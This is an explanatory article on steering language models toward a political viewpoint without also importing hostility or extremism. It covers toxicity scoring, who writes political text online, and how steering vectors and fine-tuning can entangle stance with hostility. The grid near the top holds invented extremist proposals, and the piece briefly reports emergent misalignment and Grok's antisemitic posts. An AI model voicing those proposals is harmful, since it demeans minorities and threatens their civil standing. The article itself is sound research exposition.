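# Steering a language model toward a viewpoint without importing its extremists

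## The problem and the terms needed to discuss it

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to write by imitating enormous collections of text. This training also leads them to express opinions, which developers can later shift, on purpose or by accident. A developer might want a model whose answers are closer to the political centre, or one that can argue an assigned side in a debating app.

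A developer might want a model to argue for tighter immigration as a careful restrictionist would, or for radical redistribution as a serious socialist would. The obvious material is text by people who hold the view, but thoughtful advocates may have written only a small part of it. A model that learns the case for lower immigration from people who despise immigrants could also learn their contempt, and a model that learns socialism from people who joke about guillotines has the same problem. This problem drew public attention in July 2025, when xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic comments. The company had earlier told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, Czopek reported in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (2025).

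Everyday words such as "toxic" and "radical" run several properties of a text together, and most of the confusion in this area starts there.

### Stance, tone, hostility and extremity

Stance is the position a text takes on a question, apart from how the text expresses it. *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets* (Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko, 2016) labelled tweets separately for stance and for positive or negative language, because people can express the same stance in either. *Stance Detection* (2023) gives the example of a tweet that cheerfully celebrates Trump leaving the White House, which expresses a stance against him in positive language. Such mismatches are common. *Assessing Sentiment of the Expressed Stance on Social Media* (2019) found that in two Twitter datasets, 56% and 54% of the tweets that supported their target used negative language.

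Tone is the manner of expression, which may be calm, academic, friendly, crude or hostile. Hostility is contempt or aggression toward people or groups. A sentence can be crude without being hostile, as in "this tax code is a load of crap", which insults no person or group. Extremity is how far the content goes beyond the ordinary form of a view, for instance by endorsing violence or a racial hierarchy. Some invented sentences show how these can vary independently.

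| | Tighter immigration | Radical redistribution |
|---|---|---|
| Calm and ordinary | "Cutting work visas by a fifth would give housing time to catch up." | "A tax should take everything above ten million and fund a basic income." |
| Hostile and ordinary (the rude moderate) | "Cut the visas by a fifth, you clowns. Only an idiot thinks we have the houses." | "Tax the big fortunes, and spare us the whining from those greedy crybabies." |
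| Calm and extreme (the calm extremist) | "Citizens of foreign descent should lose the vote, under an orderly and humane timetable." | "The state should intern the rich until they sign over their property, with good medical care throughout." |
| Hostile and extreme | The same demand with slurs or threats | The same demand with gloating or threats |

The tax in the top row is a radical policy but not an extreme one, because it threatens nobody's safety or civil standing. Deciding where the ordinary form of a view ends takes judgement, and people will disagree about cases such as a complete halt to immigration. A developer therefore has to set the line before looking at any results. The same grid applies outside politics. A believer in homeopathy may gently recommend it for hay fever, or just as gently recommend that diabetics replace their insulin with it.

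*Beyond Incivility* (Rossini, 2022), a study in political communication, draws a similar distinction for human writing between incivility, which is a matter of tone, and intolerance, which is a matter of substance. A comment is merely uncivil if deleting the vulgar word or the insult would make it civil and leave its point intact. Intolerance covers attacks on the rights or equal standing of groups, so it overlaps with extremity, but it also includes hate speech and threats. In a sample of 12,330 comments on Brazilian political news, Rossini found that 37.8% were uncivil and 7.8% were intolerant. Only 10.8% of the uncivil comments were intolerant, and 48% of the intolerant ones were civil.

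Incivility and intolerance overlap much more in some other material. *Beyond Hate* (Herrmann, Eder and colleagues, 2026) applied the same distinction to 2,030 memes from a benchmark for detecting hateful memes. It found that 31% were both uncivil and intolerant, 13% were only uncivil and 6% were only intolerant. About one in six intolerant memes was therefore civil, compared with nearly half of Rossini's intolerant comments. Memes from a hate benchmark are not a representative sample, but the gap shows that the overlap depends on the material. A model's chance of learning incivility and intolerance together may therefore depend on which text its developer picks.

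The fringe of a view is its extreme holders and the beliefs and manner typical of them. Entanglement means that changing one trait of a model also changes another. Rossini's figures show that human writers do separate tone from substance. Whether a model can do so depends partly on how developers build and adjust it.

### Making a model, and the three places to steer it

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a document. Anthropic, the company behind Claude, lists news articles, code and conversations from internet forums as typical examples of these documents. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which documents a family of open models, describes a mixture of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and multilingual data, totaling about 22 trillion tokens for some of the models. About 10 trillion tokens of the family's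 pretraining text are synthetic, meaning machine-generated.

A pretrained model can continue any document in the style of whoever seems to be writing it, which makes it a poor assistant. Post-training turns it into a useful one. Developers train it on example conversations, then often reward it for answers that people or automatic checks rate highly. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the post-training data is often orders of magnitude smaller than the pretraining corpus. Many developers now add a middle stage, with data that is more specialised than in pretraining and more plentiful than in post-training.

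A persona is the kind of speaker that a model's answers, taken together, resemble. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that models learn to simulate many characters in pretraining and that post-training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this account, the model has already learned to simulate both the restrictionist economist and the forum bigot, and the developer's problem is to bring out the economist without the bigot.

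Steering is any deliberate change to what a model tends to say. Many papers use the word only for changes to a model's internal activations, but the broader sense is more useful for comparing methods. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) describes a model's output as a path across a landscape. Prompting changes where the path starts, changing the activations deflects it partway, and fine-tuning reshapes the landscape.

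The system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the developer puts before every conversation, is the easiest of the three places to intervene. An example is "argue for lower immigration, politely and with evidence". The prompt does not change the model itself, and small changes in wording can alter its effect.

Activations are the long lists of numbers that each layer of the model computes as it reads and writes. A steering vector is a direction among those numbers that the developer adds while the model runs, in order to strengthen or weaken a trait. The usual recipe is the difference of means. Run texts with the trait through the model and average the activations at some layer, do the same for texts without it, and subtract:

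v = (average with the trait) − (average without it)

While the model writes, the developer replaces each activation h at that layer with h + αv, where α sets the strength. If every restrictionist text in the first pile is angry and every text in the second is calm, the subtraction can't separate restriction from anger, so the direction represents both. Matched pairs partly guard against this. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) generated 72 pairs for each concept. Both responses in a pair answered the same instruction, but only one expressed the concept.

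The third place is the weights, the stored numbers that training sets. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. It changes the weights permanently, whereas a developer can quickly delete a prompt or switch off a vector. Even so, fine-tuning and steering vectors are mathematically related. *Why Steering Works* (2026) writes a layer as a matrix W plus a constant b, and shows that full fine-tuning of the layer changes both while a steering vector changes only b. The two methods might therefore have similar side effects, but that needs testing.

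### How researchers score the results

A hundred thousand model answers are too many to read, so experiments rely on automatic scores. Three kinds are most common, and each fails to measure something that matters for this problem.

A toxicity classifier takes a text and returns a number between 0 and 1. The best known, Perspective API from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, defines toxicity roughly as rudeness or disrespect likely to drive people out of a discussion. This definition is mostly about tone, so a crude insult can score higher than a call to imprison people. In examples from *Testing Hypotheses from the Social Approval Theory of Online Hate* (2025), Detoxify, an open classifier trained on Jigsaw's data, gives 0.84 to a message calling someone a liar with a crude abbreviation and 0.51 to "Catch them and throw them all in prison."

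Extremism is harder to detect when it is expressed calmly. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) audited five commercial moderation services. Perspective missed 20.9% of the hateful texts in a set of explicit comments and 75.4% in a set of implicit ones, which avoid slurs and open abuse. OpenAI's service missed 25.6% and 33.2%. The implicit set was partly machine-written, so those numbers should be treated with some caution, but both services missed more than half of the hateful texts in a second implicit set written by people. *ToxiFrench* (2025), a study of French toxicity detection, names some of the forms that detectors miss, including "deceptive benevolence", a hateful proposal made in polite or rational terms.

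Classifiers also err in the other direction. The same audit found that the services often treat the mere mention of a group as a sign of hate. A model that talks more about immigration will probably mention Muslims or Latinos more often, so its toxicity score could rise even if it is no more hostile. Using a single training label for "hate" adds to the confusion. For *It's Not Just Hate* (Bianchi, Hills and colleagues, 2022), trained students labeled some 40,000 British and American tweets about immigration, using four labels for incivility and two for intolerance. Two existing hate classifiers detected the discriminatory tweets fairly well but mostly missed the insults, profanity and more severe hostility.

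Record-keeping is also a problem. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 papers that use or study Perspective and describes how Jigsaw retrained it without version numbers. When other researchers rescored a standard set of prompts with a later version, the number that counted as toxic fell by 49%. Perspective scores from different years may therefore not be comparable. Researchers will also be unable to rerun the old measurements after 31 December 2026, when Jigsaw ends the service (*Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*).

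Judge models are the main replacement. A researcher gives a general-purpose language model a written policy and a scale and asks it to rate each answer. This can in principle catch extreme views stated calmly, because the policy can cover them, but much depends on the wording. In the five-point toxicity scale in *Jagged Judges* (2026), the middle step mentions implicit stereotyping and the top is reserved for things like slurs, threats and explicit hate speech, so a polite argument for stripping a minority of its rights could get a middle rating. Separate scales for hostility and extremity would avoid this.

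Judges can rate stance too, though less reliably than one would like. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), a panel of three judge models rated answers from −3 (extreme left) to +3 (extreme right). On 100 answers the researchers had picked for being difficult, the panel's average correlated with human ratings at 0.626, which accounts for about 39% of the variation in the human ratings. The scale also mixes direction with extremity. Judges have political leanings, so *PoliticsBench* (2026) averaged the scores of three. The three agreed closely but still penalised a right-leaning control answer strongly, so agreement between judges does not rule out a shared bias. A study that uses such judges to compare left and right steering needs human ratings as a check.

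Forced-choice questionnaires don't need judges. The most popular is the Political Compass Test. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) describes it as 62 statements with four possible answers, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree" with no neutral option, which are converted into a position on an economic and a social axis. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) uses a careful version that presents the answers as lettered choices in both orders, reads off the probability the model gives each letter, and averages the results. Such questionnaires measure only stance, so a rude moderate and a polite one get the same result.

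The Political Compass Test is unreliable even as a measure of stance. Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, found that scores change with the phrasing of the prompt, and that fine-tuning on neutral text changes them about as much as fine-tuning on political text. A shift on the test after training on partisan material is therefore weak evidence that the model learned any politics, unless the experiment includes a comparison model trained on neutral text. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) found that the choice of questions matters too, since the same models showed a different lean on 67 policy questions from a Swiss voting guide than on a set of actual Swiss referendums. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) samples 300 configurations per model and setting, across 14 languages, to work out how much of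 a score comes from things like wording and answer format.

The alternative is to let the model write open-ended responses. *POW* (2025) prompts the model for a short essay on each Political Compass statement and has an assessor rate it. This leads to fewer refusals and is closer to what users see, but it again requires a reliable assessor.

### What success would require

A developer who wants the view without its fringe needs four things to be true of the steered model, compared with the same model before steering:

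1. The stance moves on the chosen topic.
2. Hostility and extremity do not rise.
3. Other topics stay put.
4. Accuracy holds.

The first should appear in the model's free writing as well as in its multiple-choice answers. The second needs a separate score for each property, for the reasons above, and an unchanged toxicity score is only partial evidence for it.

The third concerns spillover, a change in the model's views on topics that the training examples did not cover. A model steered toward lower immigration should not also change its opinions on abortion or vaccines. *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* (2025) covers spillover between political topics. A single position on a political compass cannot reveal spillover because it combines answers on many topics, so researchers have to check each topic separately. The most alarming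 kind of spillover is emergent misalignment, broadly harmful behaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples.

Accuracy covers both general ability and the facts of the topic. For example, a thoughtful restrictionist gets the immigration figures right, so a model steered toward that view should too. Yang and colleagues test knowledge, mathematics, truthfulness, social bias and resistance to misuse, comparing the steered model with the unsteered one on the same prompts. Much of that applies directly here.

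In their results, the intended effect and the side effects generally grow together as an intervention gets stronger. A method can therefore do well on the last three tests simply because it barely changed the model's stance, so a fair comparison requires two methods that shift the stance by about the same amount.

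## Who writes political text online, and how hostile it is

A developer who collects posts by people who want less immigration will overrepresent frequent posters, because some people post about politics every day and most hardly ever do. If the most frequent posters are also the most extreme or the angriest, the collection will misrepresent the view even if the developer gathers it neutrally.

*Inside the funhouse mirror factory* (Robertson, del Rosario and Van Bavel, 2024) argues that social media distorts people's sense of what is normal. The review helped to popularise two figures: that 10% of users produce about 97% of political tweets, and that 3% of accounts are toxic but produce 33% of all content. Both figures come from real measurements, but the measurements were narrower than the wording suggests.

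### What the studies counted

The Twitter figure comes from Pew Research Center's *National Politics on Twitter* (2019), which surveyed 2,427 American adults with public accounts and collected the 1.1 million tweets they posted between June 2018 and June 2019. A tweet counted as national politics if it mentioned a national politician, party, ideological group or institution, or an act such as voting. This definition excludes arguments about abortion that mention none of these, and includes replies wishing a member of Congress a happy birthday. Political tweets made up 13% of the total, and the most active 10% of users wrote 97% of them.

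*A small group of prolific users* (Hughes, 2019) reports from the same data that 6% of users, whom Pew calls prolific political tweeters, wrote 73% of the tweets about national politics. To qualify, a user had to post at least ten tweets in the year, with at least a quarter of them about national politics. Some of the concentration comes from this definition, since it selects people for writing about politics. Still, the median user never tweeted about national politics.

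Pew later repeated the analysis with a broader definition of political content that included social issues and current events. In *Politics on Twitter*, Bestvater, Shah and colleagues (2022) classified 959,254 tweets that 942 adults posted between May 2020 and May 2021, and found that 33% were political. A quarter of users produced 99% of the political tweets, and the median user posted three political tweets in the year. Political tweeting is therefore concentrated among a minority of users under the broader definition too. Much of this text is other people's writing, since 44% of retweets were political, compared with 8% of original tweets. A developer who removes duplicates would have much less political text than the raw counts suggest.

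These findings cover ordinary American adults on one platform. Pew excluded institutional accounts, and its sample contains few if any of the professionals who write most political journalism. People tend to drop these limits when they repeat the figure. By July 2026, the University of Bath's *The (not so) funhouse mirror factory* (2026) was giving it as "over 90% of political content online".

The claim about toxic accounts needs more correction. It comes from *Understanding Longitudinal Behaviors of Toxic Accounts on Reddit*, in which Kumar, Hancock and colleagues (2022) studied comments on all subjects, not just politics, from January 2020 to June 2021. They called an account abusive if it had posted even one comment that scored above 0.9 on Perspective's scale for severe toxicity. About 929,000 accounts, 3.1% of those that commented, met that test. They wrote 33.3% of all comments, but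 fewer than 3% of their comments were toxic, compared with 0.8% across the whole site.

The 33% is therefore mostly ordinary conversation by people who had at some point written something toxic. Occasional offenders, with a handful of toxic comments each, made up 71% of the abusive accounts and wrote 71% of the toxic comments. We would also expect abusive accounts to be busy, because a person who writes a thousand comments has a hundred times as many chances to write a toxic one as a person who writes ten. But Kumar and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.01) between how much an account posted and how toxic it was, so volume alone doesn't explain who offends.

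A developer who filtered out every account with a toxic comment would discard a third of Reddit, even though toxic comments make up less than 1% of it. Filtering individual comments would discard far less, although removing toxic posts has drawbacks of its own.

### From a share of people to a share of text

Suppose that a fraction e of the people who hold a view are extreme, and that each of them writes k times as much as each of the others. The extreme holders' share of the text is then

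share = ek / (ek + 1 − e)

The top of the fraction is what the extreme holders write, and the bottom adds what everyone else writes. If e is 3% and k is 16, the share is 0.48 / (0.48 + 0.97), or 33%, which matches the Reddit figure. Pew's 6% and 73% imply a k of about 42 for political tweets. Across all subjects, the same people wrote only about four times as many tweets as other users.

| Extreme share of the view's holders | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 16 | k = 42 |
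|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 4% | 14% | 30% |
| 3% | 6% | 11% | 33% | 57% |
| 10% | 18% | 31% | 64% | 82% |

A small fringe can therefore write a large part of the text for a view, but only if k is large. The values of 16 and 42 don't show whether k is large for a fringe, because neither group they describe was chosen for extreme opinions. One group had posted a toxic comment, and the other tweeted about politics a lot.

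In an October 2024 PBS interview by Yang, Young and Vela, Van Bavel attributed the distortion to people with extreme beliefs or ideologies, who "tend to be posting by far the most content". Pew's data allow a rough check. Hughes reports that 55% of the prolific political tweeters placed themselves near one end of an eleven-point ideological scale, as very liberal or very conservative, compared with 28% of people who tweeted, but not about politics. If 28% also holds for everyone outside the prolific group, and everyone within a group writes the same amount, then about 30% of users sit near the ends and write about 48% of the political tweets, which makes k only about 2.

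Grouping users by strength of feeling gives a much higher k. Among the users in Pew's sample who approved of Donald Trump, about half approved strongly, and they wrote 25% of all national-politics tweets. The lukewarm half wrote 2%, which implies a k of about 12. Strong disapprovers were 55% of users and wrote 72% of the tweets, while lukewarm disapprovers were 12% and wrote 1%, for a k of about 16. Both estimates are imprecise because the published percentages are rounded, but they are similar for approvers and disapprovers.

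Passionate people post far more than lukewarm ones, while people who call themselves very liberal or very conservative post perhaps twice as much as others. But neither strong feelings nor a strong ideological label makes someone an extremist. Plenty of moderates strongly disapproved of Trump, and a person can be very conservative without wanting to take anyone's vote away. People who do want that might post more than either group, or they might post less if platforms keep banning them. Based on these numbers, I expect the posts a developer collects to over-represent people with strong feelings by a lot and extremists by an unknown amount.

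Researchers who use posts to gauge opinion face the same difficulty. *What a New Study Reveals About the 'Production-Consumption Gap' on Social Media* (Iyer, 2025) describes a preprint by Oswald and colleagues that compares the most outspoken users to the tip of an iceberg. These users' posts can mislead observers about what the majority thinks and how widely opinions vary.

### Whether the hostile posts come from the extremes

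Negative political posts are somewhat more concentrated among a few users than neutral ones. *Outgroup Animosity Has Risen* (Fulay and Roy, 2023) analysed 67 million tweets and 30 million Reddit comments from 2010 to 2023 that named at least one of 215 politicians or political groups. On Twitter, the top tenth of users by number of negative tweets wrote 44% of all negative tweets, while the top tenth by number of neutral tweets wrote 38% of all neutral tweets. On Reddit, the shares were 52% and 43%.

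Those gaps of six and nine points are real but modest. The concentration is also much lower than Pew found, probably because the sample was made up of people already engaged in politics. The collection method may have lowered it further, because it usually captured only each user's last 3,200 tweets and so missed older tweets from the busiest users. Posts counted as negative if they expressed dislike or distrust of a party or politician, including blame for bad government, so many of them would not count as hostile.

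People who post heavily about politics seem to dislike their opponents more. Hughes found that 64% of prolific political tweeters gave the other party a "very cold" rating, compared with about half of those who tweeted about politics less.

In *Twits, Toxic Tweets, and Tribal Tendencies*, Hanley and Durumeric (2023) found little evidence that people further from the political centre post more hostile tweets. They collected 89.6 million tweets that 43,151 American users posted in 2022, inferred each user's position on the left–right spectrum from the accounts they followed, and averaged the toxicity scores of their tweets. The correlation between political position and toxicity was only 0.054.

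Hanley and Durumeric also fitted a model that allows for curved relationships, since a correlation like this could miss a pattern in which both ends of the spectrum are hostile and the middle is calm. Their selection procedure dropped political position from the model because it added too little. However, the model kept a related variable, the political distance between users and the people they mention. Users at the ends of the spectrum can be farther from others, so this variable may have absorbed some of the effect of political position.

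The better predictors were about whom people talked to. Users tended to be more toxic if the accounts they mentioned were toxic (a correlation of 0.318) and if those accounts spanned a wide range of political views (0.317). Still, the whole model explained only about a fifth of the variation among users who were not in the data used to fit it. This suggests that a lot of hostile text comes from arguments. A committed restrictionist who mostly writes to other restrictionists may produce calmer text than a mild one who often argues with opponents.

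The study undercuts the assumption that a developer can remove the hostility from a dataset by excluding the people furthest from the centre. It does not show that the extremes are harmless, because following many politicians of one party makes someone a partisan, not an extremist, and toxicity scores often miss calmly expressed extremism.

Much of the political talk on Reddit happens in forums that are mainly about other subjects. Rajadesingan, Budak and Resnick (2021), in *Political Discussion is Abundant in Non-political Subreddits (and Less Toxic)*, looked for political talk in 2.8 billion comments from 30,899 forums between 2016 and 2019. They trained a classifier to recognise political language and used 10,000 hand-labelled comments to correct for its errors. About 13% of all comments were political, and 49% of those were in forums where politics made up less than a quarter of the conversation.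 Without the ten forums that contributed most, the figure was still 45%.

Political talk was less toxic in non-political forums than in political ones. Using comments from 2016 and 2017, the researchers estimated that 24.4% of replies between people on opposite sides were toxic in non-political forums, compared with 29.8% in political forums. On average, political replies to an opponent in a non-political forum were also less toxic than political replies to an ally in a political forum. Talking about politics still made conversations in non-political forums more toxic, but they started from a lower level.

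The researchers could only assign a side to users who had also posted in a handful of well-known partisan forums, so the comparison leaves out people who never post there, and they may be even calmer. The finding is still encouraging for anyone collecting text. A dataset drawn from forums about immigration politics will contain more anger than one drawn from places where farmers, nurses or landlords mention immigration in passing. Those passing mentions are harder to find because they are spread thinly over thousands of forums.

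### Differences between viewpoints

In Fulay and Roy's data, which side was more hostile depended on the topic. On immigration, right-leaning users had higher odds than left-leaning users of expressing animosity toward the other side, by a factor of 2.3 on Twitter and 1.7 on Reddit. On health, left-leaning users had the higher odds, by factors of about 1.3 and 1.2. A developer who wants a model that favours restricting immigration may therefore start with more hostile text than one who wants a model that favours open borders. On health insurance, the developer of a left-leaning model may start with the more hostile text.

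Hostility also depends on when the text was written. *Online Political Discourse in the Trump Era* (Nithyanand, Schaffner and Gill, 2017) classified 130 million comments from political forums on Reddit. Until 2015, comments in Democratic forums were on average 23% more likely to be offensive than comments in Republican ones. After that, comments in Republican forums were on average 46% more likely to be offensive. The classifier could not distinguish offensive remarks from quotations of them, which may matter because people were constantly quoting campaign speeches during this period. Even so, such a large swing within a few years suggests that hostility depends more on events than on the content of a view.

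Democrats also produced at least 70% of the political tweets in Pew's later sample. Bestvater and colleagues attribute this to the greater number of Democrats on Twitter, since politics took up a similar share of the typical Democrat's and the typical Republican's tweets. Among people who tweeted about politics in the earlier sample, similar shares of Democrats (54%) and Republicans (51%) rated the other side very coldly.

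Posts expressing non-political views can come from an even more concentrated group of accounts. In the PBS interview, Van Bavel said that twelve accounts produced over 60% of the vaccine misinformation on Facebook during the pandemic, and that almost all of them were selling dubious health products. If that is right, a collection of anti-vaccine posts would largely reflect the sales pitch of a few businesses and barely include the worries of hesitant parents.

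### Why a training corpus is different

None of these percentages applies directly to the pretraining data of a large language model, because social media posts are only one part of it. Writers and editors produce much of the rest, including news, books and reference works, under rules that discourage open abuse.

Length matters too, because the concentration studies count posts, while a model learns from tokens. A 90,000-word book contains about as many words as 1,800 tweets of the maximum 280 characters, so one careful author can contribute more text than a very busy poster. Some of the studies also leave out longer writing. Kumar and colleagues dropped comments of more than 300 characters, and Fulay and Roy dropped posts of more than 240, though these longer texts probably contain most of the sustained argument.

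Hostility varies by profession even on social media. Fulay and Roy scored posts about the opposing side from −1 (positive) to 1 (negative). In recent data, politicians averaged 0.65, partisan Twitter users 0.48, journalists 0.21 and media outlets 0.13. A corpus with a lot of journalism should therefore be less hostile than Twitter, though a corpus of campaign material might not be.

Fewer studies measure training data directly. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) classified documents from four pretraining datasets and two post-training datasets. On average, politically engaged documents made up about 5.4% of the pretraining data and 2.5% of the post-training data. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in all six datasets.

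| Dataset | Stage | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left per right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | Pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.5 |
| RefinedWeb | Pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.3 |
| Dolma3 | Pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.8 |
| Dolmino3 | Pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.7 |
| SFT3 | Post-training | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.3 |
| DPO3 | Post-training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.5 |

The study's average ratio of about 3.2 to 1 combines a ratio close to 2 to 1 in the pretraining data with one above 5 to 1 in the post-training data. The imbalance is thus greatest in the small datasets that shape how the finished assistant talks. This could make it harder to get a right-leaning answer in the assistant's usual calm voice, because the model has seen relatively few examples of that combination, but these counts alone cannot confirm that guess. They also don't measure how hostile or extreme the documents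 on each side are, which is what a developer would most like to know.

If right-leaning documents are of average length, a ten-trillion-token corpus with Dolma3's proportions would contain about 200 billion tokens of them, or 2% of the total. Even if most of that text were angry, the rest would include more calm conservative argument than anyone could read in a lifetime. A model's pretraining data therefore very probably includes thoughtful versions of any common view as well as unpleasant ones.

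The social media figures apply much more directly to fine-tuning, where a developer may well scrape a few thousand posts from people who hold the view. An easy precaution is to take the same amount of text from each author, which lowers k to 1 in the formula, so a fringe of 3% supplies 3% of the text instead of 33%. The many people who hold the view but don't post about it would still contribute nothing. Equal sampling also doesn't remove the hostility that ordinary holders of the view express when they argue, so the developer would still have to check the posts.

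## Why a model might learn a view and its fringe together

The mix of writers in a dataset does not determine what a model learns from it. Mostly moderate texts could still produce a model with fringe traits, and the reverse is possible in principle. At least three mechanisms could tie a stance to its fringe. The model may treat the stance as a sign of who is speaking, averaging over real texts may mix the stance with whatever tends to accompany it, or the model may store the stance and the fringe traits in overlapping directions. The worked examples below show how large each effect could be, using illustrative numbers that nobody has measured in a language model.

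### Inferring the speaker

Knowing what sort of person wrote an article makes its next sentence easier to predict. *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) illustrates this with an invented encyclopedia in which each article is written by one of three types of author with different beliefs. When a small language model trained on this encyclopedia generated articles, about a third fit each type, rather than blending the three. The experimenters could also make the model write as a chosen type, although they had not trained it to do that.

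Authors differ in style as well as belief. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) gives the example of the BBC, which treats COVID vaccines as safe and writes formally. A model that has seen a lot of BBC text can use either the belief or the style to predict the other. Similarly, a model that expresses a restrictionist opinion could also produce the insults that some restrictionists use.

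Suppose that 33% of the texts in favour of tighter immigration come from extreme writers, as in the earlier example of a small but prolific fringe. The odds that such a text has an extreme author are then 0.33/0.67, or about 0.49. Bayes' rule gives the effect of any further cue:

new odds = old odds × (how often extreme writers use the cue ÷ how often other writers use it)

A slur that extreme writers use ten times as often raises the odds that the writer is extreme to 4.9, a probability of 83%. A cue that they use a tenth as often, perhaps a reference to a labour economist, lowers the odds to 0.049, a probability of about 5%. If this is how models generalise, calm and well-sourced examples should help keep a model from learning the fringe along with the view.

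The starting share of texts by extreme writers matters too. If it were only 3%, the slur would raise the probability that the writer is extreme to just 24%. But most of what a model has learned about who holds which views comes from pretraining, and a developer who only fine-tunes can't change that.

A calm tone may also be a much weaker cue than the reference to an economist. In Rossini's Brazilian data, 48% of the intolerant comments were civil, and the published percentages imply that about 63% of the tolerant ones were. Civility then multiplies the odds by only 0.76, which lowers the probability from 33% to 27%. The hateful-meme figures from Herrmann and colleagues imply a multiplier of about 0.2, which would lower it to 9%. These figures describe comments and memes rather than authors, so they are only a rough guide. More calm comments from the same person would lower the probability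 further, but each by less, since an extremist who is calm once will probably be calm again.

Content is probably a better safeguard against extremity than tone. An essay that proposes cutting visas by a fifth and defends the rights of immigrants who have already arrived is harder to mistake for a calm extremist's than a polite essay that doesn't mention those rights.

Marks and colleagues apply similar reasoning to training. They predict that training on an example makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that answer. In one of their examples, a model that learned to use archaic bird names then stated that the United States has 38 states, as a nineteenth-century writer might. The context of an example can change what it implies about the character. Training a model to write insecure code that nobody requested can make it broadly harmful. This doesn't happen when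 the user in the examples asks for insecure code, where writing it is evidence of following instructions rather than malice. By analogy, training on a bigot's monologue that a user requested for a play should affect the Assistant less than training on the same monologue offered unprompted. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested the arithmetic with prompts and steering vectors, but not with fine-tuning. They showed an 8-billion-parameter Llama model up to 128 example answers from a persona, such as a narcissist or a moral nihilist, and sometimes added a steering vector. In their formula, the examples supply evidence and the vector changes the starting odds, so the two effects add on a logarithmic scale. The formula's predictions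 for steering strengths not used to fit it correlated at 0.98 with the model's actual answers.

The formula also implies that a model may show little of a persona over many examples and then adopt it almost completely after a few more. If fine-tuning works the same way, a developer could find no fringe beliefs in an early test and many after adding a little more data. However, the persona questions needed only yes-or-no answers, so the experiment did not measure tone.

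### Averages that mix two traits

A steering vector can pick up hostility without any inference about the speaker, just because the developer computed it from unbalanced text. Suppose that the activation for each text is

activation = s·a + t·b

where s is 1 if the text takes the stance and 0 if it doesn't, t is 1 if the text is hostile and 0 if it isn't, and a and b are the directions for stance and hostility. Averaged over the texts that take the stance, this is a, plus b times the share of those texts that are hostile. Averaged over the other texts, it is b times their own hostile share. The difference of means is therefore

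v = a + [P(t=1 | s=1) − P(t=1 | s=0)]·b

where P(t=1 | s=1) is the probability that a text with the stance is hostile, and P(t=1 | s=0) is the same for a text without it.

If 33% of the restrictionist texts and 10% of the others are hostile, the vector is a + 0.23b. A developer who applies it at strength 4 adds 4a + 0.92b, which includes nearly as much hostility as a fully hostile text. The amount of hostility in the vector depends only on the difference between the two sets of texts, so a developer could get a vector without hostility from very hostile restrictionist texts if the comparison texts were equally hostile. Comparing the original restrictionist texts with encyclopedia articles, which are almost never hostile, would increase the hostility and give a + 0.33b.

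In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) deliberately created this kind of problem, with topic in place of hostility. They took ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark, and built vectors from two equal-sized sets of examples. One set had a natural mix of topics, while about 90% of the other came from a single group of topics. To build each vector, they took the concept's average activation and subtracted the average across all the concepts.

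With the skewed examples, the vector's cosine similarity to the topic direction was 0.849. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles, so this vector pointed mostly toward the topic. The steering score, which combines how well the concept comes through with fluency and attention to the prompt, fell from 0.565 to 0.306 on a scale that goes up to 2. When the researchers removed the topic direction from the vector, the score rose to 0.583, so the contaminated vector still contained the concept and they could recover it once they knew what to remove.

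Building the steering vector with a different method does not necessarily help. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) looks at a task in which a model labels pairs of sentences as "entailment" or "contradiction". On the contradiction items, correct answers almost always had one label and incorrect answers the other, so a vector built from the difference between them mostly captured a preference for a label. A vector built with principal component analysis, which finds the main direction of variation, had the same fault and cut accuracy on the entailment items to 44.2%.

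Matched pairs address the cause. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026) gives an example from image generation. If the prompts for an age direction compare a young woman with an old man, the resulting vector changes both age and gender, so the researchers generate balanced pairs. For immigration, each restrictionist text would need an equally calm or angry counterpart. The bracket in the formula is then zero. But this only works for properties the developer has thought to match. Pairs with the same tone can still differ in extremity, because a call to strip people of the vote can be as calm and polite as a defence of current policy.

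Fine-tuning has a similar problem, except that the comparison is with what the model would already write. If a developer takes an assistant that is almost never hostile and trains it on posts, a third of which are hostile, the training will reward it for becoming more hostile. There is no second set of text to subtract, so the developer can't balance a hostile dataset in the same way and has to change the examples or how the model trains on them.

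### Directions that overlap

Balanced data would not fully solve the problem if the model stored stance and hostility in overlapping directions. Even a vector made only of the stance direction would then increase whatever the model's later layers process as hostility.

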